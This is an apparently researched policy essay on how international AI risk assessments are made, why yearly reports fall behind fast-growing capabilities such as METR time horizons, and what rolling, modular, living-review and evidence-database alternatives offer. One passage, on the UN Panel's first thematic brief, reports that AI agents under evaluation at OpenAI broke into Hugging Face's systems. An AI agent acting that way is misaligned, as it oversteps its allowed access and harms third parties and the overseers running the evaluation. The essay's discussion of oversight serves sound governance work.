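# Rolling, modular and continuous assessment of AI risks

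## How international AI assessments are made and why they fall behind

An international AI assessment is a report in which independent scientists, with a mandate from governments, summarise the research on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. It gives officials in many countries a common account of the evidence. Two efforts now produce such assessments. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) published a preliminary report in July 2026.

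Both produce periodic reports, each published as a single document and replaced by a new edition after a fixed interval, in practice about a year. AI systems change faster than that, so parts of each edition go out of date within months. Several proposals address this problem, including a public record of findings that staff keep current, chapters updated on separate schedules, short notes on possible future risks, and briefings prompted by particular events. Knowing how the existing reports are made, and which steps take the most time, helps in judging these proposals.

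### The AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on the project's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026), the second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month.

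The chair and the writers have editorial control. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text and that the writing team of more than 30 people jointly had full discretion over its content. An Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback on drafts but has no veto. In its notice, the UK government asks for the report to explain where and why experts disagree, and dissenting views can go into the text. The report makes no policy recommendations.

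The second edition is also narrower than the first, published in 2025. It covers "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed it partly to complement the UN Panel.

Between the two editions, the team issued two Key Updates, short reports on selected developments. When the second appeared in November 2025, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers "timely updates" before the next full edition, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. There seems to have been no third, since the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists two, both older than the 2026 edition. As of early December 2026, the February edition appears to have gone ten months without a supplement.

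### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 of them. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March, so Bengio now chairs one assessment and co-chairs the other.

Under the mandate described in the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the Panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, for presentation at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states. It may also write thematic briefs on single issues when it thinks them necessary, and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, whereas the member governments of the climate panel, the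 IPCC, approve its summaries line by line.

The first product of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appeared on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue met in Geneva. The FAQ, written earlier, had promised an "inaugural annual report", but the published document was titled *Preliminary Report*. According to the Panel's web page for the report, the next annual report, which will be the first full one, will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) acknowledges that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". It lists possible subjects for thematic briefs, including child safety and the environment, but gives no dates for them.

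### Where the months go

Planning for the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report seems to have run from February to July 2025, judging by the terms of the chair's advisers. Outside specialists in each subject read the writers' early drafts. The team then combined the drafts and sent the full text to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The acknowledgements name 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Finally, the writers went through the comments and accepted those they thought right.

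Such a process needs an evidence cut-off, a date after which no new findings are added, so that the text does not keep changing while reviewers comment on it. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and came out about nine weeks after that cut-off, which is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors.

The longer delay comes after publication, while readers wait for the next edition. The time from cut-off to publication is *L* months, and the time between editions is *T* months. The age of evidence, meaning the time from the cut-off to when someone reads the report, is *L* on publication day and *L + T* just before the next edition. It averages *L + T/2* if readers are spread evenly over that period. For the AI Safety Report, *L* is about 2 and *T* is about 12, so the evidence is about two months old at publication, eight on average and fourteen at most. Eliminating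 production time would cut each of these figures by only two months, while publishing twice as often would cut the average by three months and the maximum by six.

The real ages are higher than the formula gives, because it starts counting at the cut-off. Most passages rest on work that came out well before then, and that work describes even older systems. The formula also leaves out the gap between what companies know about their models and what outsiders know. The UN Panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

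The UN Panel produced its July report more quickly, publishing it four months after the Panel's first meeting. The report's reference list includes revenue data dated 28 May 2026, five weeks before release. But there are ten months between that report and the next one. Translation also adds some delay. The Panel's web page offers the executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French.

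Diplomatic meetings determine much of this schedule. The 2026 AI Safety Report appeared in time for the summit in India, and the UN Panel's annual report has to be ready for the Global Dialogue. These dates secure an audience of ministers and officials, but they are unrelated to when important findings come out.

### The doubling time of AI task length

The time horizon, a measure that both bodies have used, shows what the delay can mean in practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses it to track their abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's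 o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The frontier figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they said the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

The 2026 AI Safety Report included the seven-month figure. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated it in February, along with the projection that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. In July, the UN Panel's executive summary gave a figure of four to seven months, which it attributed to one study of "certain software tasks". A chart later in the same report, based on METR's data, shows a doubling every 6.6 months up to October 2024 and every 4.6 months since. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's new estimate at about 3.6 months. It also reported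 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The gap between these rates looks small until it compounds. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*A/d*) over *A* months. Here is the growth that a reader of a yearly report would miss, using the ages worked out above:

| Doubling time | At publication (2 months) | Average reader (8 months) | Just before the next edition (14 months) |
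|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 4.6 months | 1.4 times | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.5 times | 4.7 times | 15 times |

The July and November figures mostly measure the same thing, since both are METR time horizons for tasks close to software work. But METR changed the test in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the November update added tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The fair comparison is between 3.6 months and the 4.6 months in the UN Panel's chart, because the seven months at the top of the Panel's range describes an older, slower period. Some of the remaining one-month difference may come from the new tasks, but how much cannot be determined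 from the published figures.

Outside checks give the doubling time some support. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is smaller than the 22% drop from 4.6 to 3.6 months. The horizons were less robust, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human testers, but testing this would require data that METR has not released.

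The growth factors in the table measure task length, and equal factors need not mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend also does not carry over neatly to work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year before.

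Even so, the trend is clear enough to matter for policy. A government that expected task length to double every seven months would plan for a little over threefold growth in a year, but doubling every 3.6 months would mean tenfold growth. The February projection of several-hour tasks by 2027 looks slow beside a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, even allowing that a 50% success rate is a low standard.

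The yearly schedule does not account for all of this lag. The original paper's abstract had already raised the possibility of faster growth since 2024, and the UN Panel's own chart included the 4.6-month figure, although its summary gave a range of up to seven months. Cautious authors choose long-run averages for headline numbers, and they would probably do the same in a monthly bulletin. On a yearly schedule, however, that choice stands for a year. METR's new estimate came less than five months after the UN Panel's report, and the next annual report is due about six months after that.

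### Why keep a periodic report

The first argument for a periodic report is that the same people review all of it as a single text. They can see whether the chapter on cyberattacks assumes the same level of capability as the chapter on loss of control. They can also object when a risk gets three pages in one place and a single confident sentence in another. Documents published in different months are not checked against each other in this way unless someone arranges it.

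A single date is also useful because everyone who cites the 2026 edition cites the same state of the evidence, and editions can be compared. Bengio and colleagues could write, for example, that AI agents now reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. A page that changes every week has no such fixed points unless its editors keep dated copies.

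Endorsements are also slow to collect, and they are somewhat weaker than they sound. The AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and its published list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States. The UN Panel, which has two members each from the United States and China, describes its report as a "broad consensus" in which no member need endorse every point. Still, a minister can point to either document as the work of experts from many countries, some of them rivals. Forty people can reach that kind of agreement on one text a year, but it is much less certain that they could do it every month.

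The readers of these assessments also have limited capacity. The UN Panel observes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. A ministry with two people working on AI can read one report a year and ask questions about it at the Global Dialogue, where every other delegation will have received the same text. Frequent updates would suit governments that already have the staff to follow them, which are mostly the ones that need the assessments least.

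Delay also gives critics time to check new results. Fithian's analysis came out in October 2026, well over a year after METR first published its time horizons, and ErnestScribbler's came out nine days after the November update. An assessment that reported the 3.6-month figure the day it appeared would have missed ErnestScribbler's analysis. This justifies waiting a few weeks before giving governments a new number, but not waiting until May.

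## What rolling, modular, continuous and triggered assessment mean

Alternatives to the yearly report are called rolling, modular, continuous or triggered assessment. These terms describe different features of an assessment, and a body can adopt any one without the others. They are easy to use interchangeably because they all suggest something more up to date.

### Four separate properties

A rolling assessment is revised at short, regular intervals fixed in advance. What counts as short depends on how fast the subject changes. Yearly revision would be frequent in a field that changes over decades, but it is slow for AI capabilities.

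An assessment is modular if one part, called a module, can be revised and published without the rest. A module might be a chapter, a brief on one issue or a table of test results.

Continuous describes the process behind the text. Staff collect and sort new evidence without a break, whether or not they publish anything that month.

A triggered assessment starts when an event occurs or a measurement crosses a threshold, under a rule set in advance. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which monitors famine risk, works this way. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) explains that the system has five levels of food insecurity, and that intervention can begin once a country crosses level 2. Crossing that threshold leads to aid or prevention, but the same mechanism could start work on a report.

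The following invented examples each have one property and lack the other three:

| Property | An assessment with this property alone |
|---|---|
| Rolling | A complete report every three months, for which the team starts a new search for evidence each time |
| Modular | A yearly report whose authors occasionally reissue a single chapter when they see fit |
| Continuous | A yearly report, published whole, whose staff log new studies every week |
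| Triggered | A complete report that a team begins only when an AI system passes a test score fixed in advance |

Someone has to watch the test scores in the last example, but following one number takes far less work than continuously collecting all the evidence on a subject. An outside body such as METR can track the scores.

The UN Panel's second thematic brief is almost purely modular. The Panel published it on 22 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a day before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. In it, the Panel argued that countries can build AI capacity with openly available or narrower models, not only frontier ones. Xinhua mentions no incident that prompted the brief, and the only earlier brief, published two months before, was on a different subject.

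Most practical schemes combine several of these properties. One example is the guidance on living reviews from Cochrane (2019), an organisation that publishes reviews of health research. A team searches the main databases every month, which makes the process continuous. Because publishing a new version every month is unfeasible, the guidance offers two alternatives. The team can publish when new evidence is likely to change the conclusions, which makes the review triggered, or at a fixed interval, such as every four months, which makes it rolling.

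### The choices behind any scheme

Anyone designing an assessment has to decide which unit to update, when to update it, what standard of evidence to apply, how to approve the text, and whether new text replaces old text or sits beside it. The terms "rolling", "modular", "continuous" and "triggered" leave several of these decisions open. For example, one body could use "rolling assessment" to mean a whole report approved by governments, while another could use it to mean a web page that three editors maintain.

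A body can use different units of assessment and different schedules for different publications. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written while governments were still negotiating the UN Panel's design, proposed three products. Working groups would write a report every six months and could add special reports on timely subjects. A committee of experts would then write a comprehensive annual report based on the working groups' reports and timed for the Global Dialogue.

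Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* also set different approval rules for different reports. A working group could release its own reports as preliminary drafts and would finalize them after consulting the expert committee. The annual report would need approval from a separate Advisory Council, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not, and the council could add dissenting footnotes. The lighter rule gets a draft to readers sooner, but readers have to understand that fewer people have endorsed it.

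The standard of evidence covers both what evidence authors accept and how thoroughly others check it. When the AI Safety Report's team issued its first Key Update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) to keep the full report's high standards and expert input. The UN Panel released its first thematic brief as an "advance unedited version", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Cochrane keeps its usual methods for judging studies, but to save time, editors can ask peer reviewers to read only the parts that have changed, with a marked-up comparison against the previous version. A reviewer who reads only the changes may miss a contradiction with an unchanged passage.

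The last choice affects anyone who cites the assessment. If new text replaces old text, readers find one current version, but a passage that a minister quoted in the spring may be gone by the autumn. Archiving earlier versions solves most of this problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, says on the web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that it will post new versions at the same link and list earlier ones below. If new text sits beside old text, every citation stays valid, but readers must work out which older statements still hold.

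### Hard cases

Suppose a body publishes an annual report in January and revises only the chapter on cyberattacks in July. The report is modular because the body published one chapter without the others. A single revision does not make the report rolling, but the chapter would be rolling if the body had committed to revising it every six months. The revision would be triggered only if a rule set in advance required it.

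The report also now has two evidence cut-offs, so the date on its cover applies to only part of it. If production takes two months and the chapter is updated every six months, its evidence will be five months old on average, compared with eight for the rest of the report. Each chapter would need its own printed cut-off date.

A supplement that does not replace the earlier edition, such as the AI Safety Report's Key Updates, is harder to classify. The Key Updates are modular in that the team published them separately, but they did not revise any of the earlier text. The foreword to the second Key Update presents it as an update to the 2025 edition, and UK government publication details give it its own number.

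A supplement therefore gives newer evidence only to people who read it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. Someone who read only the January edition that autumn would have missed the change. The Key Updates were not rolling either. AAP gives their dates as 15 October and 25 November 2025, but they covered different subjects and no regular series followed.

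An assessment requires someone to weigh the evidence and write down a judgement, so a database without conclusions is not an assessment, even if it is continuous, modular and up to date. It might list every reported AI incident within a day but leave readers to decide whether incidents are becoming more common or companies are just reporting more of them. Such a database is better described as a standing evidence base, from which authors can draw an assessment. The distinction also affects how an assessment's age is measured, because adding new records to the database does not update the assessment's conclusions.

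The UN Panel's first thematic brief was event-driven but not triggered in the strict sense. The Panel clearly wrote it because AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But no rule set in advance required the brief, since the Panel's mandate lets it write one whenever it thinks one necessary. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the Panel chose this incident before all the others it could have taken up. A published trigger would have given them an answer, even if they disagreed with the threshold.

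### How much a faster schedule gains

Engineers who work on sensor networks have a well-developed theory of the same problem, which they call the age of information. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the age of the recipient's information climbs steadily until an update arrives, then drops, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. The earlier formula for the average age of evidence, *L + T/2*, gives the age halfway up one tooth.

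The table below applies this formula to five schedules. The last column shows how much a capability measure would grow over the average age if the measure doubled every 3.6 months, the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues estimated for task length.

| Interval *T* (months) | Production time *L* (months) | Range of ages (months) | Average age (months) | Growth over the average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
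| 12 | 2 | 2 to 14 | 8 | 4.7 times |
| 6 | 2 | 2 to 8 | 5 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 2 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 times |

The calculation is an illustration. The one-month production time is an assumption, and task length measures ability, not risk.

Shortening the interval between editions helps less and less. If production takes two months, publishing twice a year instead of once takes three months off the average age, but going from four editions a year to twelve takes off only one. However often the team publishes, the average cannot fall below two months. Once *T* is shorter than *2L*, production accounts for more than half of the average age, and shortening it makes more sense than publishing more often. A quarterly report that takes one month to produce has the same average age as a monthly report that takes two, with a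 third as many editions.

The formula also treats *L* and *T* as independent, which they may not be. In a communication network, as Yates and colleagues explain, a source that sends updates as fast as it can may create a backlog, so that each update is already old when it arrives. Sending fewer updates can then make the recipient's information fresher. Expert reviewers could become a similar bottleneck. If a quarterly schedule overloaded them and stretched production from two months to five, the average age would be 6.5 months. If a half-yearly report still took two months to produce, the average age would be only 5 months.

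Regular spacing also lowers the average. When the gaps between editions vary but production time does not, the general formula in Yates and colleagues gives an average of *L* plus the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps. Two editions a year, six months apart, give an average of *L + 3* months. If the gaps alternate between six weeks and ten and a half months, the average rises to about *L + 4.7* months, because more readers arrive during the long gap. A body that publishes only when it has time therefore has a higher average than one that publishes the same number of editions at regular intervals.

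For fast-growing measures, average age also understates how much growth readers miss. Growth compounds, so reading a report a month later than average adds more to the missed growth than reading it a month earlier subtracts. If readers of the yearly report are spread evenly over the twelve months, they miss growth of about 5.8 times on average, compared with the 4.7 times calculated from the average age. For the quarterly report with one month of production, both methods give about 1.6 times.

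Frequent updates add little when a subject changes slowly. A measure that doubles every five years grows by about 10% in eight months and 3% in two and a half. Few policies would depend on the difference, so a quarterly schedule would take up reviewers' time for little benefit. Medical reviews give a rough idea of how long conclusions can last without revision. One estimate in BMJ Best Practice's *Living systematic reviews* is that 7% of systematic reviews are inaccurate on the day they appear, and that 23% of those left alone for two years have incorrect conclusions. More than three-quarters of those are therefore still right. More frequent editions would not reduce the 7%, which comes from the time spent in production.

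Cochrane reserves living reviews for questions that meet three conditions: the answer is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. Some AI subjects probably meet the first two conditions but not yet the third. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI's effects on productivity and revenue take time to appear, and that researchers then need more time to collect data on them. A quarterly chapter on those effects might contain little new, even if finance ministries want one.

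For such subjects, a body can in effect move the evidence cut-off for its conclusions to a later date without writing a new edition. After each monthly search, Cochrane posts a short note with the search date and whether the review's conclusions are still up to date. If the team has found nothing new, or only studies that are unlikely to alter the findings, readers learn that a text written a year ago still held as of last month.

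The weak point is judging what would change a finding. Cochrane acknowledges that there are no established numerical thresholds for this, even in medicine, where authors can often recalculate an average effect after each trial. Its editors must therefore approve any decision to delay adding new evidence. An AI assessment would need at least as strict a check, since many of its conclusions describe in words how serious or likely a risk is, and a team could keep declaring them up to date long after the evidence had changed.

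## A standing evidence base in place of a report written afresh

Teams that write a yearly report have to search the literature again for each edition. The staff of a standing evidence base, a public record from which authors draw their reports, would search all year and store what they found in a form that any later team could use. Outsiders could also see the findings behind a year-old conclusion, which they need to check whether it still holds.

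### How it would work

Staff would first write down the questions the evidence base covers and a search for each one. Software would then run the searches on a schedule. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for a review of Covid infections without symptoms. Every week, a script searched a literature database and uploaded 100 to 200 new records for the team to sort. An evidence base on AI risks would also have to cover preprints, company safety reports and government test results, since much of the evidence never reaches a journal.

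Inclusion rules then determine what enters the evidence base. Epoch AI, a research organisation, sets out the rules for its database of AI models in *Inclusion*. A model must be reliably documented, have a component that learns, and have actually been trained. Rules for AI risks could not require equally hard evidence because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Admitting only observed harms would leave those risks out, so it seems better to include modelling, laboratory and theoretical work and label the method used.

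Each finding would get its own record, with fields like these:

| Field | What staff enter |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, specific enough for a later study to contradict it |
| Source | The document, and whether the developer or an outsider did the work |
| Date | When the test took place and when the results came out |
| Model tested | The exact version, and how the testers got access to it |
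| Method | Tasks, settings, supporting software and sample size |
| Funder | Who paid for the study |
| Confidence | A rating, with a reason |
| Supersedes | Any earlier record that this one corrects |

Part of such an evidence base already exists for AI test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public store of results, with fields for the source, model, settings, score and uncertainty. To show why the settings matter, the paper cites LLaMA 65B, for which testers reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice knowledge test because of differences in the software that ran it.

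Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody edits it, because a change would undermine any analysis that used it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the old one gets a pointer to it. Retracted records stay, with a flag and the reason for the retraction. Batzner and colleagues call these procedures a proposal, since nobody had yet disputed any of the data.

A standing evidence base also needs to link findings to conclusions. Staff would list each conclusion of the latest report with the records that support it, and would follow a rule, fixed in advance, for when new evidence reopens a conclusion. The protocol *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, for a living review of a class of drugs, contains such a rule. Every three months the team checks for new studies, and it updates the review only if they are likely to make a substantial difference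 to the findings, for example to the direction or size of an effect. In an AI assessment, staff would flag the affected conclusion and the report's authors would decide whether to change it.

A public version history would then give the date and reason for each change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does this for Epoch's model database and includes changes users could easily overlook, such as a clarification of which models count as frontier.

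### An invented example

The models, organisations and numbers in this example are all invented.

| Field | Record 112 | Record 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model A broke into 12 of 40 simulated company networks | Model A broke into 26 of the same 40 networks |
| Source | The developer's safety report | A government institute's test report |
| Date of test | February | May |
| Model tested | Version 1, on the developer's servers | Version 1, through the public interface |
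| Method | Basic agent software, one attempt per network | Improved agent software, one attempt per network |
| Funder | The developer | A national government |
| Confidence | Low: nobody outside the company has repeated it | Medium: independent, but only one team |
| Supersedes | Nothing | Nothing |

A report published in April concludes from Record 112 that the best AI agents break into fewer than half of such networks. The developer's result of 30% comes from only 40 networks, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 18% to 45%. The rule is to reopen the conclusion if an independent result falls outside this range, although over many comparisons some results will do so by chance.

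The institute's result is 65%, so in June staff mark the conclusion as under review. Record 158 does not supersede Record 112, because both tests were sound and the agent software probably explains the difference. In July the authors publish version 1.1 of the conclusion, which gives a minority of networks for basic agent software and a majority for improved agent software.

In August the developer discovers that it miscounted and that the model had broken into 15 networks. Staff add Record 171, which supersedes Record 112, and leave the old record visible. The corrected figure of 37.5% is still a minority, so the conclusion stands, and staff note in the version history that they checked it.

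### What happened to living reviews in medicine

The idea comes from medicine, where researchers proposed living reviews in 2014. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the finding that a study's results typically took 2.5 to 6.5 years to enter a published review. Cochrane launched a network for living evidence in 2016, and the World Health Organization adopted living guidance for maternal health in 2019. Living reviews remained rare until the pandemic, when their number rose steeply.

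Many of Cochrane's living reviews on Covid went without updates. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 of them in June 2023 and found that 13 (52%) had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four had been updated more than once. It also checked 16 reviews of treatment or prevention against a list of trials maintained by an Australian guideline team. The reviews had not yet included 119 of the 241 relevant trials.

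Cochrane's record was better than most. Heron and colleagues found that 34 of 97 living reviews on Covid (35%) had been updated by November 2022. De Silva and colleagues cite a survey of 213 living reviews on all subjects, of which 38% had been updated, and another of 64 Covid reviews, where the share was about half of Cochrane's. Some reviews were too new to need an update, but that explains only part of the shortfall, because even after more than a year, only seven of the 22 reviews that Heron and colleagues dated to the first half of 2021 had been updated.

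Readers often could not tell which reviews had lapsed. Natarajan and colleagues describe a survey of 76 living reviews, none of which carried a notice that updates had stopped. Of those with a planned schedule, 42% had not been updated for more than three times the planned interval.

*Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that authors updated 36.7% of 8,141 ordinary Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions, typically after almost five years. Authors updated 48% of Cochrane's living reviews on Covid in about three years. The living format therefore seems to have led to more updates, though far fewer than authors had promised.

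A missed update also matters less if the conclusion would have stayed the same. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. Among 204 updated reviews that pooled results on a main outcome, only eight, or 4%, changed their conclusions. But De Silva and colleagues found that six of the 12 updated living reviews on Covid reported changed conclusions. The samples are small, and authors may have updated the reviews whose conclusions they expected to change. Still, AI capabilities change more like the Covid evidence of 2021 than like the evidence on an average medical question, so a lapsed record on them would probably mislead more often than the 4% suggests.

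De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors, who between them had worked on 14 of the 25 Cochrane reviews, about why updates stopped. The interviewees mentioned lost funding, waning commitment as their normal work resumed, and the burden of sorting through search results. Editorial delays also grew. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. In the review by Heron and colleagues, a search in March 2020 found 89 records and one in February 2021 found 4,213, more than the core team of seven could handle. The team recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to give at least three hours a month.

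Some teams did keep updating their reviews. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) reports monthly searches and three full updates in two years. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of Covid treatments 48 times, according to Natarajan and colleagues, and the review grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. The organisation has permanent staff and member governments that wanted the answers, which may explain why its review continued when those run by volunteer teams did not.

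### What exists for AI

Several public databases already do parts of this work for AI. MIT's AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically monitors the news for AI incidents, while the AI Incident Database relies on people to submit news reports. Epoch AI tracks models, and Every Eval Ever stores test results.

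| Database | What an entry records | How often it changes | What it lacks for judging risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | A risk that a published framework describes | About twice in 2025 | Likelihood and severity |
| OECD monitor | An event in the news | Daily | Verification |
| AI Incident Database | An event and the news reports about it | As people submit reports | A representative sample |
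| Epoch AI's model database | A model and facts such as its size and training compute | Daily | Evidence of harm |
| Every Eval Ever | A test run and its scores | As contributors submit results | Test settings, in most cases |

The AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its team found 43 of the documents through a systematic search in April 2024 and added the other 31 from expert recommendations. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), the team said it intended to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it seems to have published only two. The second, announced in December 2025 in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

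An entry in the repository shows that someone has described a risk, which is weak evidence about the risk itself. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI systems interacting. This could mean such risks are unlikely or that authors have neglected them. The team also acknowledges that the repository does not capture how risks affect one another. It has since added other datasets to the MIT AI Risk Initiative site, along with a prototype tool that links the collections. One of these datasets is a survey of experts on which risks are likely to cause the most severe harm. The repository lacks this kind of judgement, but the survey records expert opinion, not new findings.

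The OECD's monitor is far more current. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it analyses about 1,000 news events a day and uses language models to pick out incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The OECD does not verify the reports. The software writes each summary when it adds the event and attaches further articles for only four days. If an investigator finds a month later that AI was not involved in an accident, an article reporting the finding is likely to become a separate event, and the original entry may never change.

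The software also applies the word "hazard" loosely. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries. Recent hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years. Because the total includes such entries, it is a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

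The AI Incident Database is weak in a different way, because its contents depend partly on media coverage and on how long submitters keep looking. TIME reported that the number of incidents in it rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributed part of the rise to growing media attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter said they stopped looking when the articles contained nothing new or when they ran out of time.

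Small biases in reporting can compound into large ones. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If 80% of highly visible incidents passed each filter but only 60% of less visible ones did, about 26% of the visible incidents would reach the database (0.8^6), compared with 5% of the others (0.6^6). Even if both kinds of incident were equally common, the visible kind would appear more than five times as often in the database.

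The percentages in this calculation are invented, but the direction of the bias is well established. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of incidents in *AIAAIC*, another incident database, came from the United States, and recommends regular audits for misclassified entries.

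Databases of models and test results contain more reliable numbers. Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,500 models, although staff may add details such as training compute well after a model first appears, according to *Database updates*. These figures help show how fast developers are scaling up, but they are not evidence about harm.

By May 2026, Every Eval Ever had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Most lack information that a careful reader would want. In 98% of the rows, Batzner and colleagues could not tell which platform the testers had used to run the model. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. When two sound tests give different results, the maintainers keep both results and do not rule on which is correct.

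None of these projects appears to link its entries to the conclusions of an international assessment. For example, a new test result can enter Every Eval Ever without anyone checking whether it contradicts the AI Safety Report.

### A UN hub that leaves the analysis to others

The UN could collect the evidence and let others interpret it. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University discussed this option in a September 2025 article for The Global Observatory. She compared four ways the UN monitors risks, which differ in who collects the data and who analyses it. For climate change, one international body does both. In the data-hub approach, the UN gathers data from many sources and national bodies analyse it. The World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal is one such hub.

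Fournier-Tombs expected the UN Panel to start with a global assessment and suggested that an observatory, such as those of the OECD and UNESCO, could support it. She did not propose such a hub as a substitute for the Panel's report. The observatory would track a defined set of measures in as many countries as possible, ideally the same ones each year to allow comparison. The Panel would use the results in its reports, and anyone else could analyse them.

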